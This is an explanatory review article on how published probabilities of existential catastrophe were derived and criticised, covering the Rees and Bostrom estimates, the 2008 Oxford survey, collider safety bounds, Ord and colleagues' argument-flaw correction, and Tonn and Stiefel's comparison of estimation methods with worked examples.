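# Academic reviews of the evidence behind existential risk estimates

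## What a probability of existential catastrophe claims, and how its evidence can be judged

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a comparably permanent loss. Researchers consider natural hazards, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, and human-made ones, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence. Since about 2000, some have published probabilities of existential catastrophe from these hazards, partly to compare them and decide which deserve attention first. Because there are no past human extinctions to count, these probabilities rest on thinner and more varied evidence than an insurer's figures for house fires. A small academic literature examines that evidence.

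Published probabilities of catastrophe can differ both in what they measure and in how they were reached. In 2003 the British astronomer Martin Rees put the odds that our present civilisation would survive to the end of the century at no better than fifty-fifty. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) gives, as a typical numerical estimate, an annual chance of 1 in 10 million of an extinction-level asteroid impact. The first number is five million times the second, but the ratio means very little because Rees was considering the end of civilisation from any cause over roughly 97 years, while the asteroid figure covers human extinction from a single cause in a single year. When Hulme (2017), in *X-Risks and Human Destiny*, asked Rees what calculation lay behind his odds, Rees answered that "we can't really calculate it". The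 asteroid figure derives from astronomers' counts of objects that cross the Earth's path.

A usable estimate needs an event, a severity, a time span and a method, and any of these can get lost when one author copies from another. Rowe and Beard took their asteroid figure from the planetary scientist Chapman (2004), who put the chance of an impact by a body 2 to 3 km across at "probably" less than 1 in 100,000 during the next century. Dividing by a hundred years gives their figure of 1 in 10 million a year, but they dropped both the "less than" and the severity. Chapman called this object a civilisation destroyer and thought it plausible that billions might die as social and economic institutions collapsed, which is far short of extinction. Such an impact would release about a hundredth of the energy of the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs. An asteroid able to cause human extinction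 would presumably have to be larger, and larger asteroids are rarer, so the true figure for extinction should be lower than the one Rowe and Beard print, though Chapman's paper gives no way of telling how much lower.

Descriptions of Rees's odds have drifted in the same direction. *The Economist* (2019) presented them as a roughly 50% risk of human extinction, and *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) also lists them among estimates of extinction.

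### Extinction, collapse and what lies between

Extinction is the easiest of the outcomes to define and perhaps the hardest to cause. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, across all the environments people live in, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. A disaster that killed 99% of eight billion people would leave 80 million alive. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Greaves (2023) notes that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy, so the concern is premature extinction. Greaves adds that if *Homo sapiens* gradually evolved into another intelligent and sentient species, its disappearance would not in itself be a catastrophe.

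Societal collapse differs from existential catastrophe because it can happen in one country but not its neighbours, and the survivors may rebuild. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* defines it as a steep decline in a society's capacity to perform essential functions such as providing food, housing and security. The definition also needs a threshold, since a society can lose some capacity and still function.

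A global catastrophe is larger in scale but also need not be permanent. The glossary in *Climate Endgame*, an article on extreme climate change, defines it as the loss of at least a quarter of the world's population and severe disruption of critical systems such as food supply, within years or decades. At today's population, that threshold is about two billion deaths.

Permanence distinguishes an existential catastrophe from other catastrophes. Greaves gives three examples that stop short of extinction: a nuclear war or pandemic after which the survivors live at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns; a totalitarian regime that takes lasting control of the whole world; and climate change so extreme that it greatly and permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support. Permanence also makes the concept hard to apply. Greaves observes that someone living just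 after a totalitarian takeover could not know for certain whether the regime would last, and so could not be sure that an existential catastrophe had occurred. Unlike an estimate of extinction, an estimate of existential catastrophe therefore has to include a forecast about recovery. Anyone who estimates both over the same period should give extinction a probability no higher than that of existential catastrophe, because extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe.

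Sources define existential risk differently. The United States Code limits it to outcomes that would cause human extinction, and Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) do the same in an assessment for the US government by the research organisation RAND. *The existential risk space of climate change* reports that existential risk can be either a subset of global catastrophic risk or a synonym for it. Beard and colleagues define it most broadly, including extinction, the collapse of civilisation and any major catastrophe commonly associated with these, because they are reviewing methods and the studies they review do not agree on a definition.

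These differences can matter more than any difference in method. The level of harm above which an event counts as an existential catastrophe is its severity threshold, and moving it can change an estimate a thousandfold. In a 2015 report for the Global Challenges Foundation that Rowe and Beard catalogue, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gave two probabilities for nuclear war in the next hundred years. One was 5%, for a war that could set off a chain of events ending in extinction or in a collapse without recovery. The other was 0.005%, for that final outcome. The two are linked by a simple product:

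P(catastrophe) = P(triggering event) × P(catastrophe, given the triggering event)

The two numbers imply that such a war would lead to extinction about one time in a thousand. Anybody who quotes the 5% as a probability of extinction is assuming that the war would certainly cause it. Beard and colleagues warn readers that their review covers methods for finding the probability of a threat, and that for many of the threats they list, such as nuclear war, the severity of the event is a separate question.

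### Frequency and degree of belief

Probability itself has two common meanings. On the frequentist view, a probability is the proportion of trials in which an event happens when the trials go on for long enough. A coin has a 50% chance of heads because about half of a long run of tosses come up heads. On the Bayesian view, a probability is a degree of belief. A person starts with a prior, meaning the probability they assign before seeing some piece of evidence, and revises it by Bayes' theorem:

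P(hypothesis, given evidence) = P(evidence, given hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) ÷ P(evidence)

Degrees of belief are subjective but not arbitrary. As Beard and colleagues stress, people who hold them should explain their reasons, and others can then challenge those reasons or add to them.

Human extinction has no frequency, because it has never happened, and nobody would be left to record it if it had. Rowe and Beard report that almost all scholars of existential risk accept the Bayesian meaning of probability, while some people in public health still distrust it. An estimator can therefore either state a degree of belief outright or count related events that have happened, such as smaller impacts, laboratory accidents or nuclear near misses, and reason from those to the catastrophe.

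The second option is partly more objective, but it always takes some judgement to get from the event that has been counted to the one that hasn't. Chapman describes the evidence as getting weaker at each stage even for asteroids, which are about the most favourable case. Astronomers know fairly well how often bodies of a given size hit the Earth. They know less about what an impact does to the environment, and even less about its effects on human society, which determine whether civilisation survives.

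### From a yearly risk to a century's

Authors quote risks per year, per century, or up to some date such as 2100, so comparing them usually means converting. If the chance of a catastrophe in any one year is p, the chance of getting through that year is 1 − p. The chance of getting through T years in a row is that number multiplied by itself T times, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is whatever remains:

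P = 1 − (1 − p)^T

A yearly risk of 0.004, an illustrative figure used by Rowe and Beard and also by Beard and colleagues, gives a risk over a century of P = 1 − 0.996^100, or about 33%. Multiplying 0.004 by 100 gives 40%, which is too high because it counts a century more than once if the event happens more than once in it. For very small risks, the two methods give almost the same result. The asteroid figure, a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million, becomes about 1 in 100,000 over a century by either method. Converting it to a century reduces the apparent gap between it and Rees's odds from a factor of five million to one of fifty thousand, though this still compares the risk from one cause with the risk from all causes.

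The formula assumes that the yearly risk is constant and that each year is independent of the others, and either assumption could be wrong. Rees's fifty-fifty estimate for the century is equivalent to a constant risk of about 0.7% a year. But Rees was worried about technologies that keep getting more powerful, which suggests that the risk rises over the century. If the risk changes, the chance of surviving the century has to be calculated by multiplying together the separate survival chances for each year.

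Independence fails in a less obvious way when the yearly risk is unknown. Suppose it is equally likely to be zero or 0.8%. The average is 0.4%, and putting that into the formula gives 33% for the century, as before. The correct answer is 28%, half of the 55% that a yearly risk of 0.8% produces over a century. The years are not independent because surviving the early ones is evidence that the yearly risk is zero.

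Real hazards may not behave like repeated coin tosses, but assuming they follow a pattern is just as easy a mistake to make. Rowe and Beard give an example from the catastrophe modeller Gordon Woo. Six earthquakes struck Parkfield, California, between 1857 and 1966, about 22 years apart, so forecasters expected the next in 1988. It came in 2004. If they had assumed a constant 1-in-22 chance each year, a wait of 38 years would have had a probability of about one in six, and the delay would not have been very surprising.

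The same arithmetic shows that a past without a disaster is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose someone thinks the yearly risk of some disaster is equally likely to be 0.4% or 0.04%. A century without the disaster has a 67% chance under the higher rate and a 96% chance under the lower. By Bayes' theorem, a hundred uneventful years should reduce this person's belief in the higher rate from 50% to only 41%. When evidence moves beliefs so slowly, the conclusion depends mostly on the prior, and Beard and colleagues accordingly call priors disproportionately important in this field. Even the drop to 41% is doubtful for a disaster that would have left no observers, because people can only look back on a history in which they survived. This distortion is known as the anthropic shadow.

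Nearly every estimate also assumes some level of effort to prevent the catastrophe, but publishing the estimate may itself lead people to take precautions that lower the risk. Beard and colleagues therefore read estimates as conditional on business as usual, with people making about as much effort as they were when the estimate appeared. If the risk later fell because people took more precautions, that would not show that the estimate had been wrong.

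### Where the numbers come from, and three ways to review them

These probabilities come from four broad sources. Extrapolation derives a probability from the frequency or size of past events, such as eruptions in the geological record. Modelling breaks a catastrophe into steps or components, gives each a probability and combines them. Expert elicitation collects probabilities from experts, through either a quick survey or a longer procedure in which they exchange reasons and revise their answers. Individual judgement is one person's probability, given without a defined procedure that links the evidence to the number. Rees's fifty-fifty estimate is an example. Many published estimates draw on more than one of these sources, and Beard and colleagues distinguish ten methods instead of four.

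A reviewer of existential risk estimates can rate a method in principle, by asking how informative it would be if applied properly. They can also classify a published estimate by the method that produced it, or judge how well the estimate's author applied that method. Reviews often conflate these three tasks, which causes a good deal of confusion.

Rowe and Beard classify Chapman's asteroid figure as expert opinion. Beard and colleagues classify it as individual judgement, because Chapman presents plenty of evidence but no specific method for drawing his conclusion from it. Both labels can fairly be disputed. By 2004 astronomers had found 55% of the near-Earth asteroids more than 1 km across and had shown that none of those would hit the Earth in the next century. Chapman reasoned that few bodies of 2 to 3 km remained undiscovered, and that the chance of a collision with one of them was correspondingly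 small. This is closer to extrapolation from a count, though his claim that such an impact would probably destroy civilisation is an individual judgement.

The label matters because a reader may apply the method's rating to the estimate. If individual judgement is rated badly, Chapman's figure looks weak, although the part of it that concerns collisions rests on some of the best data in the field. Even with the right label, a reader cannot tell whether the survey was complete enough to support the number, or whether anyone should apply the word "extinction" to it. Only the third task can establish that, and it requires going back to the original paper. A reviewer who rates a method by its published examples may make the opposite mistake and mark the method down because people used it carelessly. Beard and colleagues accept that any of their methods can be implemented well or badly, so readers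 can learn little about a particular number from its method's rating alone.

Four publications form the core of the review literature. Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel compared methods in *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks* (2013). A 2018 working paper by Rowe and Beard catalogues published figures and the methods behind them. In 2020, they and James Fox expanded it into a review of 67 claims about 13 kinds of hazard, and Seth Baum published a reply the same year. More recent reviews include the RAND assessment by Willis and colleagues and *Extinction of the human species*.

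## Early checks on individual estimates, 2000 to 2010

Before anyone compared methods, a few estimates circulated from one author to the next. *Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?* (2006), a short article for the World Economic Forum by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, listed several, including Rees's fifty-fifty odds and the Canadian philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction over the next five hundred years was above 30%. Bostrom himself had argued that it would be misguided to put the probability below 25%.

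These estimates cover different events and periods, so they agree less than they appear to. Leslie's 30% is the risk of extinction over five centuries, or about 7% per century if spread evenly, while Rees's 50% is for a milder event in a single century. Bostrom conceded that such figures rely heavily on subjective judgement, and that people who think the risk is high may be more likely to publish books about it.

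### Four much-quoted numbers

Bostrom's 25% estimate first appeared in *Existential Risks* (2002). The paper describes hazards ranging from the misuse of nanotechnology to asteroid impacts, and adds some indirect considerations, such as biases in how people judge risk. Bostrom offers the 25% as a "subjective opinion" rather than calculating it from the hazards, and says that the best estimate may be considerably higher. He explains that he has no room to elaborate on how the indirect arguments bear on the estimate.

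The 25% estimate also has no end date, and it covers existential catastrophes other than extinction, such as a permanent halt to technological progress that leaves everyone alive. Converting it into a probability of extinction by 2100 would require assumptions about how much of the risk is extinction and how much of that falls before 2100. Bostrom's practical conclusion doesn't depend on a figure as high as 25%, since he thought that even a 1% risk would justify serious study.

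Rees was more specific about time, but described the event in more than one way. In an interview for Vision's *Our Fragile Future*, he said the odds meant a 50% chance that civilisation would suffer a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war. He thought human extinction unlikely, and said so again fifteen years after the book in Undark's *On Humanity's Tenuous Future*. Rees also told Vision that he was no expert in many of the relevant sciences and had tried to quote people who were. In *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, a review of the book, the British diplomat Crispin Tickell doubted the odds and expressed more faith in human ingenuity and good sense. Rees gave no calculation to check, so a critic could do little more than state a different opinion.

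The third number, a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, was an assumption rather than a forecast. The Stern Review, a 2006 report to the British government on the economics of climate change, used a discount rate, the rate at which economists mark down future benefits to compare them with present ones. Nicholas Stern saw no good reason to value people's welfare less because they will live later, except that they might not live at all. The review therefore used the 0.1% chance of extinction as its pure rate of time preference. If consumption grows by 1.5% a year, and a doubling of consumption halves the value of an extra pound, the full discount rate is 1.6%.

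An assumed risk of 0.1% a year compounds to about 9.5% over a century (1 − 0.999^100), a figure people have since quoted as a risk of extinction. Taken literally, the assumption also implies that humanity has only about one chance in 22,000 of lasting another ten thousand years. Rowe and Beard call this kind of use "out of context" and warn that such figures are easy to misapply.

The fourth number came from a group. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, report an informal survey that they circulated among participants at a conference in Oxford in July 2008. They asked for a best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100, at three levels of severity. These were the median answers:

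| Hazard | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
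| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Overall | not asked | not asked | 19% |

The severity threshold greatly affects the median estimates for some risks and does not affect others at all. For nuclear war, the median for extinction is a tenth of the median for a billion deaths. The two medians are equal for superintelligent AI, as if any AI disaster that killed a billion people would kill everyone.

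As a rough check on consistency, combining the eight extinction medians as if the hazards were independent gives about 16%. The figure should be slightly lower because some hazards overlap (a nuclear war is also a war). That leaves three or four percentage points of the median overall estimate for hazards not on the list, including the climate disasters and totalitarian world government that some respondents added. The gap may not mean much, though, because the median of respondents' overall estimates need not equal a total calculated from the medians for each hazard.

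Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results cautiously. They left out blank answers, but if some people meant a blank as zero, the published medians are too high. They also expected the survey's format to bias the answers, because people tend to assign more probability to a category once it is split into named parts. They expected further bias because vivid disasters come to mind easily. Their report plots the individual answers as dots but doesn't give the number of respondents or their areas of expertise. Everyone in the sample had chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophes, so Bostrom's worry about who writes the books applies here too.

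### The Moon as evidence

Physicists were meanwhile arguing about very small probabilities. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that the collisions could create a black hole, shift empty space into a lower-energy state that would destroy everything it reached, or make a strangelet.

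A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. A stable, negatively charged strangelet would attract nuclei, absorb them and grow, perhaps until it had consumed the Earth. Theory suggested that no such object could form at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). Physicists also found evidence that depended less on theory in cosmic rays. These fast particles from space have been producing similar collisions for billions of years.

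Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, written for the laboratory and revised in 2000, used the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it. Their calculation goes as follows:

1. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays have struck iron on the Moon's surface about 10^28 times.
2. A strangelet made this way would usually be moving fast and would break up in the lunar soil. If one in a million survived, the record is worth about 10^22 collisions.
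3. The Moon is still there, so the chance of a dangerous strangelet per collision is probably below about 1 in 10^22.
4. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years. Multiplying gives a risk below 2 × 10^-11, or 1 in 50 billion.

This version uses iron in place of gold, and energies lower than RHIC's. With iron at RHIC's energies, the bound weakens to 1 in 100,000. With gold at the lower energies, it is 1 in 500,000. With gold at RHIC's energies, the closest match to the experiment, the bound is 1, so the Moon's survival places no limit on the risk. Jaffe and colleagues considered the version with iron and lower energies a fair comparison, because they expected strangelets to form more easily at low energies. They said their case for safety rested on physical theory, not on these bounds.

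Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, questioned the second step because of the strangelets' speed. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest and survive, but one made on the Moon might always move fast enough to shatter. They therefore considered the rare collisions between two cosmic rays in space, some of which are also nearly head-on. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift in the gas between the stars, end up inside new stars and destroy them in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see at most about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy. From this, Dar and colleagues derived a bound on the risk of 2 × 10^-9 a year, or 2 × 10^-8 over RHIC's ten-year life, and concluded that it was safe to run the machine for 500 million years.

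The argument from the survival of stars also has a loophole. Jaffe and colleagues pointed out that a strangelet might last long enough to come to rest in matter on Earth but decay during the millions of years a star takes to form. They thought this scenario highly contrived, but accepted that observation alone could not provide a wholly satisfactory bound on the risk.

### What a small probability costs

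In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003, published in *Risk Analysis* in 2004), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent asked whether the bounds were small enough. He multiplied them by the six billion people then alive. The bound from supernovae allows up to 120 expected deaths, and the weakest of the useful lunar bounds allows up to 60,000. Kent argued that nobody would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, and that a risk-averse society should consider a gamble with the same expected death toll at least as bad.

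He also compared the bounds with existing safety policy. Under British guidelines on radioactive waste, the risk of killing about five people could not exceed one in a million a year. Applying the same standard to the world's population gives a limit of about 10^-15 a year, two million times stricter than the supernova bound. Giving weight to future generations could lower the limit to 10^-22.

These figures are upper limits on the risk, so they do not show that the collider was dangerous. Kent stressed that the true risk could be zero, and would be exactly zero if current theory were right. He disputed the claim that the bounds were reassuring by themselves. He had good grounds, because the first version of the Brookhaven review said that bounds as weak as 1 in 10,000 left a comfortable margin of error. The reviewers withdrew such remarks after he objected. The figure of 500 million years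 was also a mistake, because if the yearly risk were at the bound, running RHIC for that long would destroy the Earth with a probability of about 63%.

Alvaro De Rújula, who helped derive the supernova bound, objected to calculating expected deaths, calling it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Others suggested that an artificial risk was acceptable if it was smaller than the natural risk of extinction by asteroid, roughly 10^-9 a year. Kent replied that the existence of an unavoidable danger hardly justifies adding to it. A better objection, which he partly granted, is that the experiment's small chance of a very valuable discovery might offset its small chance of disaster. But nobody at Brookhaven had argued for accepting the risk on those grounds.

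Kent also looked for the source of an older estimate. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent found no such probability in the wartime analysis of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. He asked Hans Bethe, a leading figure in that work, who suggested that Compton had made the number up. In 2015, Kent noted that one of the lunar bounds in the journal version of his own paper was double the correct value.

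### Survivors as witnesses

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) raised a different problem. The Earth's long survival is poor evidence that planets are rarely destroyed, because nobody could be living on a destroyed planet to observe it (the effect behind the anthropic shadow). Other planets and old stars can provide evidence about strangelets and black holes, because those bodies could have been destroyed without harming the Earth. A collapse of empty space is harder to study, since it would spread at the speed of light and kill any observers at the moment they could see it.

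Max Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If collapses were frequent, few regions of space would last that long, and most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. They compared the Earth's date with a model of planet formation and concluded with 99.9% confidence that sterilising catastrophes from space happen less than once in about a billion years. They then assumed that such events would happen naturally at least a thousand times as often as accelerators would cause them, which gave an upper bound of 10^-12 a year on the risk from accelerators.

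Kent (2005) also disputed this in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*. If planets face a constant risk, Kent observed, a planet's chance of surviving its first few billion years doesn't depend on when it formed. The Earth's late formation is therefore informative only about catastrophes that can also act before a planet exists. That rules out asteroids but not a collapse of space, which could prevent planets from forming, so the objection seems weakest for the scenario that most needed the new argument. Kent's second objection is harder to answer. On cautious assumptions, the Brookhaven review supports a factor of only ten between natural and artificial risk, not a thousand, which raises the bound to 10^-10 a year, or 0.6 expected deaths annually.

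### When the argument itself may be wrong

By 2008, the collider debate had produced several revised bounds and at least one safety argument with a gap that its authors had missed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this experience into a general point. A scientist who calculates a probability of one in a billion has shown only that the catastrophe has that probability if the argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then:

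P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of catastrophe at P(X|A) = 10^-9 if its argument is sound, the chance of a serious flaw in the argument is P(not A) = 10^-3, and the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw is P(X|not A) = 10^-4. The case where the argument is sound adds about 10^-9 to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 10^-7. The total is just over 1 in 10 million, about a hundred times the report's figure, and 99% of it comes from the possibility of error. Making the report's calculation more precise would barely change the total.

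As evidence of how often scientific arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model which implies that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all journals faced the scrutiny that leading ones do. They treat this range as a lower bound because many errors never lead to a retraction, though they allow that physics may be more reliable than medicine. They also divide an argument's soundness into three parts: an adequate background theory, a model that fits the situation, and correct calculations. The supernova argument takes around 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a modelling or calculation error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, far more than the risk the argument was meant to bound.

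The weak point of the method is P(X|not A), which Ord and colleagues call the most difficult term to estimate. In the example above, the second term exceeds the first only if P(X|not A) is greater than about one in a million. Setting it at 10^-4 multiplies the report's estimate by a hundred, while setting it at 10^-8 leaves the estimate almost unchanged. Ord and colleagues' own illustration uses 10^-3, which raises one in a billion to one in a million. All three values are individual judgements, and we can't tell which is right from the failures of other safety arguments, because a safety argument can be badly flawed even when the machine is harmless.

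The answer also depends on what counts as a flaw. Flaws are common if the term covers any error, but most of these would hardly affect the risk. Errors that overturn the conclusion are rarer, and each one matters more. Anyone who combines the frequency of minor errors with the consequences of disastrous ones will overstate the total.

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then P(X|not A) must be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a value that low without a substantive argument. Yet the 0.1% in their earlier illustration would pass this test, so the verdict depends heavily on a number that nobody knows how to measure.

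They also suggested adding independent arguments, so that the conclusion survives if one of them fails. The LHC's physicists had partly done this for black holes. The physicists argued that the black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would probably keep an electric charge, so any danger would already have been apparent when cosmic rays produced them, and that even if both claims were wrong, the survival of dense stars would rule out a rapid disaster. Their published analysis gave no probability, but Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote it, spoke of probabilities below 10^-40 at the 2008 Oxford conference, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Replacing 10^-9 with 10^-40 in the worked example lowers the total by only 1%.

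The formula changes large estimates much less. If an argument for a 19% risk has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the correction changes the result by less than 0.1 percentage points. But the survey's 19% is a summary of guesses, and Bostrom's 25% and Rees's 50% are personal opinions. None of them comes with an argument that anyone could rate as 99.9% likely to be sound.

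## Tonn and Stiefel's comparison of seven methods, 2013

Most of the well-known estimates from the 2000s were opinions or assumptions. In *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks* (2013), Tonn and Stiefel of the University of Tennessee wrote that researchers and commissions called the risk of human extinction high, but that none of their estimates rested on a rigorous method suited to the task.

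The complaint is fair for estimates of total risk but too broad for estimates of single hazards. The physicists who studied RHIC explained their reasoning in enough detail for Kent to find the weak steps, though they produced an upper limit on one danger, not an estimate of total risk.

Tonn and Stiefel compared possible methods for estimating the probability of extinction. Beard and colleagues describe this as an evaluation "from an ideal perspective". Rowe and Beard sorted the published figures by method five years later, which Tonn and Stiefel had not done.

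Tonn and Stiefel compare four methods they call traditional and three they call innovative. The traditional methods are simple elicitation, the whole-evidence Bayesian approach, evidential reasoning with imprecise probabilities, and Bayesian networks. The innovative ones are influence modelling based on environmental scans, elicitation anchored on extinction scenarios, and possible-worlds modelling. All seven need human judgement at some stage, and they differ mainly in how far they break the question down before anyone supplies a number.

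### One number, or one for each threat

In simple elicitation, an assessor thinks about everything relevant and states a probability of extinction. Tonn and Stiefel also call the result a holistic assessment, reached through "informed reflection and contemplation". The method takes very little work, but nobody else can inspect the reasoning, as with Rees's odds.

In the whole-evidence Bayesian approach, as Beard and colleagues explain it, the assessor lists mutually exclusive threats, then judges how probable each one is and how likely it would be to cause an existential catastrophe. They multiply these two probabilities for each threat and add the products to get the total risk. When new evidence arrives, they use Bayes' theorem to revise the numbers.

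Suppose, with invented figures, that an assessor gives a 2% chance that a pandemic will end humanity within some period, 3% that a war will, and 5% that something else will, leaving 90% for survival. The assessor then learns of a new vaccine technology and judges this news half as likely if a pandemic ends humanity as under any of the other three outcomes. Using Bayes' theorem, the assessor halves the pandemic figure and rescales all four figures so that they again add up to 100%. The pandemic risk falls to about 1.0% and the total risk from 10% to about 9.1%. A critic who thinks the vaccine matters less can replace the factor of one half and recalculate.

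Requiring threats to be mutually exclusive causes problems because real threats overlap. A war could start a pandemic, and either could wreck the food supply. When several threats contribute to an extinction, the assessor must decide which one to attribute it to and avoid counting it twice.

Tonn and Stiefel illustrated this kind of reasoning with a possible estimate of existential risk. Rowe and Beard record two hazard figures from the paper, 4% a year for a pandemic and 2 in 100,000 a year for a supervolcanic eruption. The pandemic figure comes from a 2006 article by Troy Day and colleagues, who counted about ten influenza pandemics in 250 years and called this evidence anecdotal.

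None of those pandemics came close to ending humanity, so the calculation needs both the 4% and the probability that a pandemic causes extinction. The yearly extinction risk from pandemics would be 4 in 100 million if one pandemic in a million caused extinction, and 4 in a million if one in ten thousand did. The historical record provides the frequency of pandemics but almost no evidence about which of these probabilities is closer to the truth.

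Beard and colleagues left the illustrative estimate out of their review of published claims. They thought Tonn and Stiefel clearly meant only to show how the reasoning works, not to seriously estimate the probability. This seems right, and quoting the total as a forecast would add to the poorly supported numbers that Tonn and Stiefel complained about.

### Leaving part of the probability uncommitted

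An assessor who gives extinction a probability of 10% must ordinarily give survival 90%, which can be a problem when there is little evidence. Humans' ability to adapt to new environments is some reason to expect survival, but it may not be a reason to divide the remaining probability in any particular way.

Evidential reasoning removes the requirement. The assessor states how much each piece of evidence, taken separately, supports survival and how much it supports extinction, leaving out any prior opinion. In an example from Beard and colleagues, evidence of human adaptability gives 30% support to survival over the next thousand years and 10% to extinction. The other 60% is uncommitted. It represents how far this evidence fails to settle the matter, not a third outcome. On this evidence alone, the probability of extinction lies between 10%, if none of the uncommitted part belongs to extinction,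 and 70%, if all of it does. These limits are the lower and upper probabilities.

The assessor then has to combine the pieces of evidence. Beard and colleagues mention "combination functions" for this step but do not attribute a particular rule to Tonn and Stiefel. A standard choice is Dempster's rule, from Dempster–Shafer theory. De Pretis and co-authors name that theory as one of the two most prominent alternatives to standard Bayesian reasoning when the relevant probabilities are unknown.

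To see how the rule works, suppose a second piece of evidence gives 0.2 to survival, 0.2 to extinction and 0.6 to neither. Dempster's rule multiplies every part of the first assessment by every part of the second:

| | Second: survival 0.2 | Second: extinction 0.2 | Second: uncommitted 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: survival 0.3 | 0.06 survival | 0.06 conflict | 0.18 survival |
| First: extinction 0.1 | 0.02 conflict | 0.02 extinction | 0.06 extinction |
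| First: uncommitted 0.6 | 0.12 survival | 0.12 extinction | 0.36 uncommitted |

The products for survival add up to 0.36, those for extinction to 0.20, and 0.36 stays uncommitted. The remaining 0.08 comes from cells where one piece of evidence supports survival and the other supports extinction. The rule discards this 0.08 and divides the other three totals by 0.92 so that they add up to 1, which gives about 0.39 for survival, 0.22 for extinction and 0.39 uncommitted. The probability of extinction therefore lies between 22% and 61%, a narrower range than either piece of evidence gave alone.

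Other rules for combining the assessments give different ranges. The range is 20% to 64% if the assessor treats the conflict as uncommitted instead of discarding it, and 15% to 75% if the assessor averages the two assessments. An estimate that gives a range without naming the rule is therefore incomplete.

Dempster's rule also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. An assessor who entered the adaptability evidence twice would narrow the range from 10–70% to about 14–52% without learning anything new. This mistake is easy to make in a field where authors often cite one another.

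Dempster's rule can produce stranger results when analysts disagree strongly. Suppose two analysts estimate what would cause human extinction if it happened. One gives 99% to an engineered pandemic and 1% to an asteroid, and the other gives 99% to nuclear war and 1% to an asteroid. The rule assigns the asteroid a probability of 100%, even though both analysts think it very improbable, because it is the only cause to which both give any probability.

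### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can represent how threats influence one another, which a simple list handles poorly. It is a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain, such as whether a war occurs, and arrows run from causes to effects. Beard and colleagues explain that the modeller starts from the outcome of interest and works backwards through the conditions that could cause it. Each node has a table giving its probability for every combination of states of the nodes pointing to it.

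A small invented example shows what this adds. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if both the food supply and the medical system fail. Either could fail by itself, but a nuclear war would probably destroy both. The modeller supplies these numbers:

- The probability of nuclear war is 10%.
- If there is a war, the food supply and the medical system each have an 80% chance of failing.
- If there is no war, each has a 5% chance of failing.
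- Once it is known whether there is a war, the two failures are independent.

The overall chance that the food supply fails is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 12.5%, and the same goes for the medical system. Anyone who multiplied these together as if they were independent would put the chance of catastrophe at 1.6%. The network instead calculates the chance of a double failure separately for war and for peace:

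P(catastrophe) = 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 6.6%

The correct figure is about four times the naive one because a single event can cause both failures, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Beard and colleagues cite work by Khakzad and colleagues showing that Bayesian networks handle such failures far better than fault trees, which combine the probabilities of component failures through AND and OR gates. They also cite a proof by Bobbio and colleagues that every fault tree can be rewritten as a Bayesian network, so the only drawback of switching is a more complex model.

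Modellers can also use the network to reason from effects back to causes. If they learn that the food supply has failed, but not why, Bayes' theorem raises the probability of war from 10% to 64%. That in turn raises the probability that the medical system has failed from 12.5% to 53%. They can use the same procedure to update every probability in the network after near misses or other partial evidence.

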